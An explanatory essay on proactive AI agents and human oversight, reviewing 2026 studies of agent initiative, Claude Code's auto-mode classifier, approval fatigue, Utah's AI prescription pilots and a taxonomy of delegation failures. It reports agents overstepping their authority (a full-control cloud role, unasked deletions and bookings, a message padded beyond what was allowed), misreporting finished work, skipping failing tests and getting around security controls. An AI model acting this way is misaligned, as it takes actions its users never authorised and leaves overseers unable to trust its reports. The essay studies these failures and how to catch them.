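In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as assistants on PARE-Bench, which has 143 tasks on a simulated phone. Another AI model plays the user, who never states their goals and has to tap through the apps screen by screen. The assistant sees the taps and the incoming messages. If the user has a half-written shopping list and a flatmate texts that they are running out of soap, the assistant might propose adding soap to the list. It can look things up freely but can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal.

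| Model | Tasks completed | Turns on which it made a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the fewest proposals and had the most accepted. Using the values in the workshop example, each proposal would have been worth about 2.9 to the user. If it had acted without asking, each action would have lost the user about 0.45, so the researchers were right to make it ask. It was also inconsistent, completing 61 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts but only 18 per cent every time.

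The simulated user often looked for more information before accepting or rejecting a proposal. This happened with 18 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 75 per cent of Gemma's. An assistant might suggest a meeting based on an email when the user has seen only its first line in a notification. The suggestion may be good, but the user can't judge it yet.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones still misjudge when to help. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The researchers invented 400 episodes from everyday life and stopped each one at various points. There the agent could search the person's email, calendar and files, and then do nothing, point something out, prepare something or carry it out. The judges accepted 73 per cent of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 70 per cent from Claude Opus 5.5.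 In 61 per cent of the rejected responses, the agent had stepped in too early or gone too far.

Holding back often worked well. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30 per cent of its responses. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4 per cent, and the judges accepted 56 per cent of its responses. Agents also did better when they looked things up. Among responses that only drew the person's attention to something, the judges accepted 59 per cent when the agent had read relevant files or records and 41 per cent when it hadn't.

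An agent can also infer the goal correctly and still do more than the person allowed. In one episode, the person's stored instructions allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent that message, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same instruction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected the message.

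The episodes were invented, only one person judged each response, and the judges had broadly similar backgrounds. People with different backgrounds might welcome more initiative. The result about overstepping is more reliable than the exact scores because it held for every kind of need and in all ten areas of life the episodes covered.

### What an unrequested action costs

Oh and colleagues tested agents over longer periods. Their Proactivity-Gym has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. They tested 23 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work, but it went exactly as far as the user wanted only 52 per cent of the time. It also put urgent work ahead of less urgent work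 in only 52 per cent of cases, and every other model did so in less than 20 per cent.

Thirty students and professionals read scenarios and rated the agents in them. In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before it books any review session. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it books a useful session in a free slot without asking and reports it afterwards. Even so, participants' trust tended to fall sharply after steps like this. On a five-point scale, trust dropped by 1.86 points on average when an agent went from respecting such preferences to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

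Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for this kind of drawback unless a designer builds it in. The user in the language class wanted the session but also wanted to be asked. An agent that estimates only whether the user wants the session will be very confident and still do the wrong thing. AI judges also missed this problem, giving Claude Opus 5 high marks for trustworthiness although it often went further, or less far, than the user wanted. Tests that rely on AI judges probably understate how serious overstepping is.

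When participants imagined an agent that competed with what they were doing, only 27 per cent accepted its help, even though the work was correct. When they imagined the agent doing the work overnight, 98 per cent accepted it, even if it needed correcting in the morning. This suggests that, besides staying silent, asking or acting, an agent could prepare something quietly and show it later. In Pei's tests, models prepared something without carrying it out in only 4 per cent of responses. The participants only read about the help, however, and reviewing a pile of overnight drafts every morning may be less appealing in practice.

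### Predicting the next two minutes

All the users in these tests were imaginary. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone recordings from 20 real people, made in 2021. A model turned 1,800 hours of screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of what each person did. For each person, the researchers then trained a small model, LongNAP, on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. It had to predict the next eight actions, about two minutes of activity, from the previous 16.

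LongNAP writes a note guessing what the person is doing, uses it to search its notes from earlier days, and then revises the guess. In one example, a researcher has just read harsh reviews of a paper, and the earlier notes show that this person puts off rewriting and tends to share out work on the messaging service Slack. LongNAP predicts that the researcher will look at the experiment results and then message the co-authors.

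Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past, and 0.21 for the small model trained only to imitate the person's actions. About 17 per cent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, meaning they got the activities mostly right but some details wrong. Among its most confident predictions, 26 per cent did.

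By the workshop's thresholds, the average prediction would not justify even asking a question, and the most confident ones would barely justify it. The comparison is loose, because guessing eight actions in a row is harder than guessing whether someone wants a reminder. The researchers also stopped training for lack of money while the scores were still rising. Some people were easier to predict than others, with LongNAP scoring 0.46 for someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys and 0.30 for the least predictable participant.

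Predictions also get worse as they go on. In *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026), about 19.5 per cent of actions in the first quarter of an accepted prediction were exactly right, compared with about 14.7 per cent in the last quarter. Many rejected predictions were partly useful, but errors elsewhere spoiled them. This supports Horvitz's advice that an unsure assistant should do less and do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

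### Finding a want or creating one

Even a perfect LongNAP would predict only what people do, which may not be what they want. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want a model that helps with procrastinating. They have nonetheless released a demonstration, SleepWalk, that hands LongNAP's predictions to an agent to carry out. Past behaviour can't show why the workshop owner has gone years without chasing unpaid invoices. He would welcome an agent's help if he never had the time, but resent it if he hates chasing people.

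A suggestion can also create the want it seems to predict. If the owner says yes only because the agent brought up his invoices, the agent still records a correct prediction. Systems that learn from their users can then learn from such cases. LookOut counted an email as relevant to scheduling whenever the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, and some users may have done so because LookOut had offered. LongNAP learns by waiting to see whether people do what it predicted. Its predictions could not have influenced the behavior in the 2021 recordings, since nobody had LongNAP on their phone. But the researchers also offer a version that keeps learning from live use. If that version also made suggestions or acted on its predictions, it could improve its score by making its owner more predictable.

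The benchmarks can't detect whether an assistant's suggestions change what people want. In PARE-Bench the user's goals are fixed before the assistant says anything, and Pei's tests leave out how people respond to the help. Some of Khan's participants worried about this influence. One turned off the setting that let SpotMe interpret the data, because having an AI "tell me what to think about these patterns" felt risky. Another kept the suggestions about where to look next but thought they might create "a certain agenda". Both were talking about a website they had explored for less than two hours, and the study had no comparison group, so it didn't measure whether the suggestions influenced them.

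*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that proactive systems have a more basic problem than bad predictions, because they choose among actions within a task whose goals and relevant facts they take as given. They treat ignorance as a low probability attached to something already in their model, and they cannot represent what the model leaves out. The agent that proposed a late fee for the bereaved customer might have been 97 per cent sure that the owner charges fees on invoices that old. No calculation from the accounts could have lowered that figure, because they don't record deaths.

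The paper concludes that designers should focus more on how far each action commits the person than on how independently the agent acts. An agent with a weak understanding of the situation can look around, ask, or take steps that are easy to undo, but it should not do anything irreversible. The paper argues persuasively that the problem exists, but its solution is less developed. It reports no experiment and leaves open how an agent could measure its own understanding, and an agent can't become more cautious about gaps it doesn't know it has. Designers can still use the advice about reversibility now, and it fits Horvitz's rule. They can set the penalty for an irreversible mistake at 200 rather than 20, to allow for facts the agent doesn't have, and the agent will then need to be 99.5 per cent sure before it acts alone.

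People's wants have always come partly from other people, so influence in itself can't be the objection to systems that anticipate those wants. A good secretary suggests a meeting before the boss has thought of it. An employer that enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out decides the matter for many of them, and a colleague's remark over lunch can change what someone works on for a month. A good suggestion often shows someone what they would have wanted if they had thought of it.

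Kaur and colleagues draw on research finding that initiative at work helps where a job leaves room for discretion and mistakes are easy to correct, but causes conflict otherwise. Employees who overstep learn where the limits are from complaints and the loss of other people's goodwill. Agents trained to finish tasks don't get this feedback unless someone builds it in. A pension default is also public and the same for everyone, so staff can compare notes and object to it together. That is harder with an agent's suggestions, which are private and differ from person to person.

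The strength of this effect is mostly unmeasured. The closest experiment is Anthropic's trial, in which analysts usually chose the method their agent secretly favoured. But those analysts already had a task, so the trial shows that agents can influence how people do a task, but not whether they can influence which tasks people choose.

A developer could test whether an agent is predicting what people want or giving them the idea by having it hold back a random tenth of its suggestions and recording what people do without them. If a workshop owner chases overdue invoices just as often when the agent hasn't mentioned them, the agent was predicting what he wanted. If he chases them only when the agent brings them up, the idea came from the agent. It may still have been a good idea, and the developer could ask the owner whether it was, preferably a month later, when he has heard back from the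 customers.

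## Approving what the system proposes

When an agent proposes an action, a person has to approve or reject it before it takes effect. This decision can catch a mistake, as when the workshop owner struck out the late fee for the bereaved customer. It also sets the limit of what the agent may do in the owner's name, even when every item on the list is right.

To catch a mistake, the approver has to understand what the action will do and know some reason against it. The owner did both in seconds, because the list showed names and amounts and he knew the people. Other proposals are harder to understand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. A human approver would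 have caught it only by knowing what that role allowed, which may not be clear from its name.

### What a yes covers

People can approve a whole plan or a single action, such as deleting a file. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to take one action. This gap overstates any difference in how carefully they read, since rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for a better one, and most single actions are harmless. But plans may still be easier to review, because a plan arrives once, near the start, and describes the task in words, while a permission prompt shows a line of code when the user is busy with something else.

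Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every step the system takes to carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel copies of a project's code. The agent searched the shared server for branches that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user had authorised a clean-up but not this deletion, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

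Auto mode uses software to approve individual actions. A separate model reads the user's messages and the command the agent proposes, and blocks the command if it looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. In an early test on 52 real commands that had overstepped, it let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier, such as a yes to a similar action, as consent. Users who click "don't ask again" likewise extend one approval to every action of that kind.

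### Clicking through

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscribers and published figures on human approval to justify the change. Users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with 93 per cent in the company's earlier post. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many things stop paying close attention.

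The 97 per cent approval rate is, by itself, little evidence of whether people are paying attention. If two commands in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect approver will still approve 998. To measure attention, researchers need to include commands they already know are bad.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

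| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column of numbers shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

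About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because about five in six of the testers who saw the command early approved it.

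The test probably understates how well careful people check commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live customer database would presumably look harder. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic partly addressed this in an earlier post, reporting that the model, which it calls the classifier, wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff.

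Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But the systems may flag different things in the two modes, and the people who choose each mode may differ. The company gains when its agents run for longer, and it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Even so, it advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

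Many users had stopped approving actions before the default changed. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. For these people, the alternative to auto mode was no check at all, so auto mode is clearly an improvement.

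### Stepping in later

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run with every action approved automatically, but they also interrupted it more. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

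Both figures can rise because they measure different ways of objecting. A user who approves each action can refuse at the next prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. With the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to object while the agent is working. An experienced user may object at least as often as a beginner, but later in the work.

Anthropic treats the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also an unusual group, because people who didn't trust the agent had probably given up long before reaching 750 sessions. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out in mid-February, so anyone with that many sessions had averaged about five a day. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching dangerous commands. The most common reason,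 at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical details or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had already got enough help.

An interruption also has to come in time. Someone can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program and restore the old version, but can't take back an email that has been sent. Anthropic estimated from almost a million actions on its public API, the service other companies use to build on its models, that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. For most of the rest, a late objection is enough. The estimate relies on Claude's own judgment of each action, and nearly half the sample is software work, which is easy to test and undo.

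Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such a rule creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence supports this for code. It concedes that the shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Regret without a mistake

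These figures all concern the first job of approval, catching mistakes. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied the second in *Assistant or Actor?*. They gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier. In one task, the agent had to email a professor, and it sent the message to a test account without showing it to the student first. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, the students rated this task 4.65 and the other four between 2.40 and 2.85.

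All 20 remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, although its task was to draft and send one. One student had approved the plan but still expected to approve the sending. The student wanted a safeguard "even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written", because there might have been something to add or leave out.

Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authority. It also appeared in a job with much less at stake. The agent planned a two-day schedule, and eight students were surprised that it had also saved a file to their folder.

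The researchers had rated a different job, in which the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to hand in, as having the most at stake. Yet this was the job where students wanted least to be asked first. The agent only named the file, and the student would still have submitted it. The researchers suggest that people want to approve actions that they can't undo and other people will see. The five jobs differ in too many ways to show which of those features matters.

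Some of the unhappiness may have been about the writing, since the email had the lowest success rating, 3.70, and the other jobs scored 4.30 or more. After each job the researchers also asked what was most confusing or risky, which invites complaints. Every student did the jobs in the same order, with a version of OpenClaw that didn't preview emails. Still, the result matches the experiment by Oh and colleagues, in which trust fell when an agent booked a useful language session without the confirmation its user had asked for.

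### Utah's shrinking reviews

Software developers drifted away from approving actions, while Utah has scheduled the same change for medical prescriptions. The state can suspend its licensing rules for a trial, and on 5 October 2026 it began letting an app from Nolla Health prescribe for adults with mild to moderate acne. The app scans the patient's face, takes a medical history and picks from eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician must check each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly check of at least 10 per cent, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

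Only the review of the first 100 patients is approval in the strict sense, because patients may already be using the cream by the time of the later reviews.

An earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for review before renewals are issued for the first 250 patients, review afterwards for the next 1,000, and then a monthly check of 5 to 10 per cent. Doctronic must also demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter refusing to suspend the pilot. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

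Such a schedule can miss a fault by chance. The table gives the probability that a fault appears at least once among the patients whose prescriptions physicians review, assuming they recognise it whenever they see it.

| Patients with full review | Fault affects 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, first 100 (before issue) | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Acne, first 500 (before or after) | Over 99% | 99% | 39% |
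| Renewals, first 250 (before issue) | Over 99% | 92% | 22% |
| Renewals, first 1,250 (before or after) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 71% |

The schedules will therefore expose common faults and miss many rare ones, as will the sample that follows. If the renewal pilot handled 1,000 requests a month and physicians checked 100, they would almost certainly find a fault affecting one renewal in 20 within a month of the software update that caused it. They would take about ten months, on average, to find a fault affecting one renewal in 1,000.

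The table also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If physicians recognised faults only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching a fault affecting one patient in 100 among the first 100 acne patients would fall from 63 to 13 per cent. Physicians reviewing a patient's prescription are presumably more careful than the testers were. Utah could check by mixing in invented patients with wrong prescriptions and counting how many of those prescriptions the reviewers stop.

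Some evidence suggests that the reviewers do read the cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the renewal pilot's first five months, reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew and called 31 per cent of its refusals overly cautious. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the system had gathered, so they would not know about a symptom it never asked about. One of the company's founders also said that it could now tune the system to approve more requests. Any such change would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence, because the system that later works alone would differ from the one physicians checked.

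Harms that develop slowly are the hardest for early review to catch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wasn't consulted before the renewal pilot began, warned that patients who keep refilling without proper assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A physician who looks once at a 90-day renewal is unlikely to notice this. It is less of a concern in the acne trial, where the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, than with Doctronic's draft list, which includes blood thinners.

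Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that such pilots turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts the phased review among the renewal pilot's meaningful safeguards. The two views are compatible, because the early stages test the system far more thoroughly than the later sampling does. The weakness is that someone has to decide when the early evidence is good enough, and the schedule has much less detail on when to bring full review back.

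### Where to ask

The workshop owner's figures show when a prompt is worth having. A question costs him 1 and an unwanted reminder costs him 20. If 3 per cent of the agent's actions should be refused, asking about each one saves him 0.6 on average, less than the 1 it costs. If the actions are irreversible and a mistake costs 200, asking saves him 6. But this assumes that he notices every bad action. If he noticed only 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did, the saving of 6 would fall to about 0.8, again less than the question costs.

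There is a case for asking people for approval less often and choosing the moments better. If an agent stopped only before the 0.8 per cent of actions that Anthropic counted as irreversible, a person would see eight prompts in every thousand actions, few enough to read. The students would probably have accepted something similar. All of them objected when an email was sent before they had seen it, but they cared much less about being asked in the other jobs. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews.

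People could set such rules themselves for each kind of action, so that the system always asks before sending email but never before searching files. Pochampally and colleagues recommend this, but they worry that people faced with too many options will pick something far too permissive. The command-line rules that Claude Code users wrote suggest that this concern is justified.

The counterargument is that a right to refuse can be valuable even if people rarely use it. A town council may approve nearly every building application because architects know what it would turn down and don't draw it. Its low refusal rate would then be a sign that the power works. An AI agent will adjust its proposals like this only if its owner's refusals reach it, through its instructions or its training.

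Anthropic's comparison also leaves out the refusals that people are best placed to make, those based on something only they know. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so anyone paying attention had reason to stop them, whoever the user was and whatever they wanted. The late fee was an ordinary, correct charge, and only someone who knew about the death would have refused it. Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it couldn't have known. The 800 commands that auto mode blocked and people approved are good evidence that software should screen for danger, but almost no evidence of how often people refuse for reasons that only they know.

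People can have a right to refuse without being asked to approve every action, though. In Utah's renewal pilot, patients can ask for a human physician at any point and pharmacists can send any renewal to one, but the system doesn't need approval from either to run. This applies in every phase, including the last, when physicians check only a sample of renewals. The state will also track how often patients and pharmacists do this, so a rise in referrals could reveal a fault that the sample missed.

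This works only if people learn of an action while they can still refuse it. A patient knows which pills have arrived, and a pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The owner could have the agent hold its emails for an hour and give him a list of the recipients' names. He would still need to look at the list, but checking eleven names at once takes much less effort than answering eleven separate prompts, and he will see the bereaved customer's name there.

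Neither arrangement would have helped the accountant. Her script's rule about identical rows didn't delete anything from the bank's records or send anything to anyone, so a system that asks only before irreversible or visible actions would not have stopped to ask. She might have found the rule by reading the script, if she could read Python, or by checking its results against a month with a double payment.

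## Supervising the work and checking the result

The accountant could still catch the rule that deletes duplicate payments, either while the agent is writing the script or when she checks the finished one. Supervision and verification overlap in practice because work often goes back and forth between a person and an agent several times before the person accepts it.

### Seven stages of supervision

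Park and colleagues watched each of their 19 developers work for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, such as fixing faulty orders in a trading system. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise agents. From the sessions and the diagrams, the researchers derived seven stages:

1. Plan: set the goal, the limits and the tests of success.
2. Monitor: watch the agent as it works.
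3. Wait: leave it running and do something else.
4. Review: compare the finished work with what was wanted.
5. Teach: tell the agent what to correct.
6. Manual fix: make the correction oneself.
7. Update assets: record what the task taught in files that agents will read next time. Not everyone does this, or not after every task.

Sheridan's operators made a plan and then taught it to the machine by translating it into commands. An agent can follow a developer's plan directly, so teaching now means correcting the agent. Sheridan counted assessing the result as part of monitoring, but the developers treated review as a separate job. Some of them had not watched the agent work, and one sometimes watched YouTube while it ran. Learning, the last stage, has also changed, because developers write down what they learn for the agent, whereas Sheridan's operators kept it in their heads.

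The accountant isn't a developer, but her script would go through the same loops. She writes out her rules, the agent drafts a plan, and she changes it twice before accepting it. She watches the agent work for a few minutes, sees nothing odd and goes back to her other work. If she had seen it preparing to write to the ledger, she would have stopped it and returned to the plan. She runs the finished script on February, and the result matches her own figures. On March, it lists as missing a payment that reached the bank on 2 April. She tells the agent to include the first days of the following month, then reviews the new result. She corrects a wrong column heading herself because that is quicker than explaining it, and checks the output again. Finally, she adds a line to the agent's standing instructions about payments that arrive after the month has ended.

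She has corrected the script twice, but it still deletes duplicate payments. Both times, she was fixing something she had noticed, and nothing in February or March drew her attention to the duplicates.

The seven stages plausibly describe how experienced developers work, but the evidence has limits. The researchers showed the developers Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, which may have influenced them, and 40 minutes is short compared with jobs that run for days.

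### Three ways to save attention

To see how supervision works outside a study, the researchers also read 102 Reddit threads with almost 13,000 comments, posted between May and August 2026. They marked 1,114 passages about supervision in 30 of the threads. Of these passages, 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. The counts suggest that reviewing finished work now demands more thought than monitoring work in progress, but they don't show how developers spend their time, because people discuss what troubles them.

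The developers had three main ways of saving attention. Many put more work into the plan. One listed the files the agent could change, the behaviour to expect and what the agent must not touch. Another wrote one line defining when the job was done, such as when a particular test passed and nothing outside a particular file had changed. Some developers said that, with a good enough plan, they could leave agents running for days.

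Others used more agents to supervise the work. One developer had agents watch for other agents that were stuck, and several had models from different companies review each other's work because they expected each model to miss different problems. Reviewing agents seemed to do better with narrow assignments. One developer ran separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity after finding that a reviewer told to look for everything gave generic advice.

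The third approach was to make repeated corrections permanent by automating them. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that checks for those faults before anyone saves the code. Some developers used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. A hook runs even if an agent with a lot to keep track of overlooks a written instruction.

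Plans, reviewing agents and hooks all take time to set up and maintain, and nobody has measured whether they save attention overall. Plans and hooks work only for mistakes that someone has already thought of. If the accountant knew about the duplicates, she could add a check that lists them every month. Only a reviewing agent might find the rule without her help.

### What goes wrong, and what people notice

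Users complain about many things besides wrong answers. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They searched the posts for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds in seven groups, a classification they call MANDATE.

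| Group | Share of reports | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% | The agent got stuck and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | The agent denies that it can send email, though it has access to a Gmail account |
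| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent rewrites a text when the user wanted only advice |
| Overconfidence or flattery | 6.8% | The agent gives wrong answers with great certainty |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and reservations |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent marks them to be skipped |

These shares show what people post about, not how often the failures happen. When the researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the share of people who had met each kind was unrelated to its share of the Reddit reports. Unprompted recall was no better a guide to frequency. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

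Each of the 73 users rated five of the kinds of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice, so each kind received 14 to 17 ratings. The more serious kinds were generally harder to notice. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two orders were exact opposites. Users rated getting around a security control the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and expected it to be hard to notice. They rated an agent misstating which tools it has at only 1.8 for seriousness.

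Some of this correlation may also come from people imagining the worst about failures that hadn't happened to them. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did, and few had experienced the most serious kinds. Only five of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose information. But these counts may be too low, because people can report only the failures they noticed. An agent may have bypassed a control on the other 12 people's computers without their knowing.

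Misreporting is a particular problem for supervisors, who often rely on the agent's account of its work. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. People who described how they would respond to this kind of failure tended to say they would check the work themselves. After a different failure, in which an agent changed too much, one participant began reading the code changes before saving them, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

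### What a check is worth

Checking takes effort, and the person who does it often isn't the one who gains most from it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and the employer judges only the result. The worker decides how often to delegate and how much effort to spend on checking, represented by *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

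| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the worker gets the task right by hand | 75% |
| Chance that the AI gets it right | 65% |
| Cost to the worker of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| Cost to the worker of checking | *s* |
| Worker's gain if the result is right, and loss if it is wrong | 8 and 6 |
| Employer's gain if the result is right, and loss if it is wrong | 14 and 12 |
| Share of the worker's costs that the employer bears | 30% |
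| Verification reliability, *r* | Differs between workers |

These values come from the researchers' example, except that they vary the cost of working by hand from 0 to 5, and 2.5 is the midpoint. Verification reliability is how good a worker is at catching errors for a given effort. The chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2*rs*), where *r* is reliability and *s* is effort. At half effort, a worker with a reliability of 1 catches half of the AI's errors, and a worker with a reliability of 0.3 catches 23 per cent.

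Doing the task by hand is worth 2.0 to the worker, which is a 75 per cent chance of gaining 8, minus a 25 per cent chance of losing 6, minus the cost of 2.5. The same calculation with the employer's figures gives 6.75. If the worker delegates and doesn't check, the chance of success falls to 65 per cent, but the cost falls to zero. This raises the worker's expected payoff to 3.1 and lowers the employer's to 4.9.

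Checking can make both of them better off. Catching an error is worth 8 to the worker, because redoing the task costs 2.5 and has a 75 per cent chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8. The AI makes an error 35 per cent of the time, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2*r*, so it brings in 5.6*r* for every 1 it costs and is worthwhile only if *r* is more than 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

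| What the worker does | Chance that the result is right | Worth to the worker | Worth to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking (reliability below 0.18) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks at effort 0.49 (reliability 0.3) | 71% | 3.2 | 6.25 |
| Delegates and checks at effort 0.68 (reliability 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A good checker working with a mediocre AI system does better than either could alone. But if the checker's reliability is below about 0.37, the employer gets a worse result than if the worker had done the task by hand. This is true even of workers with a reliability between 0.18 and 0.37, who do check the system's work and believe they do so conscientiously.

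### Why small differences lead to large ones

Checking effort is zero at a reliability of 0.18, climbs quickly to about 0.5 at a reliability of 0.3, and then levels off at about 0.7. Although checking effort rises without a jump, the amount of work delegated jumps from nothing to everything. Each extra task that the worker delegates is worth as much as the last, so if delegating one task is better than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still.

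Someone who checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile switches from doing the task by hand to delegating it when the effort of doing it by hand reaches 1.4. If that effort is 1.39 for one such worker and 1.41 for another, the first does every task by hand and the second delegates every task without checking the result. Their employer gets about 7.1 per task from the first and 4.9 from the second.

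Neither worker has made a mistake. Both know exactly how often the AI is wrong and choose what is best for themselves. Complacency and too much trust in machines are common explanations for poor checking, and both do occur, but they aren't the cause here. The problem arises because a wrong result harms the employer more than the worker, while the worker bears all of the effort. If both sides had the same stakes, the worker would delegate only when it also suited the employer.

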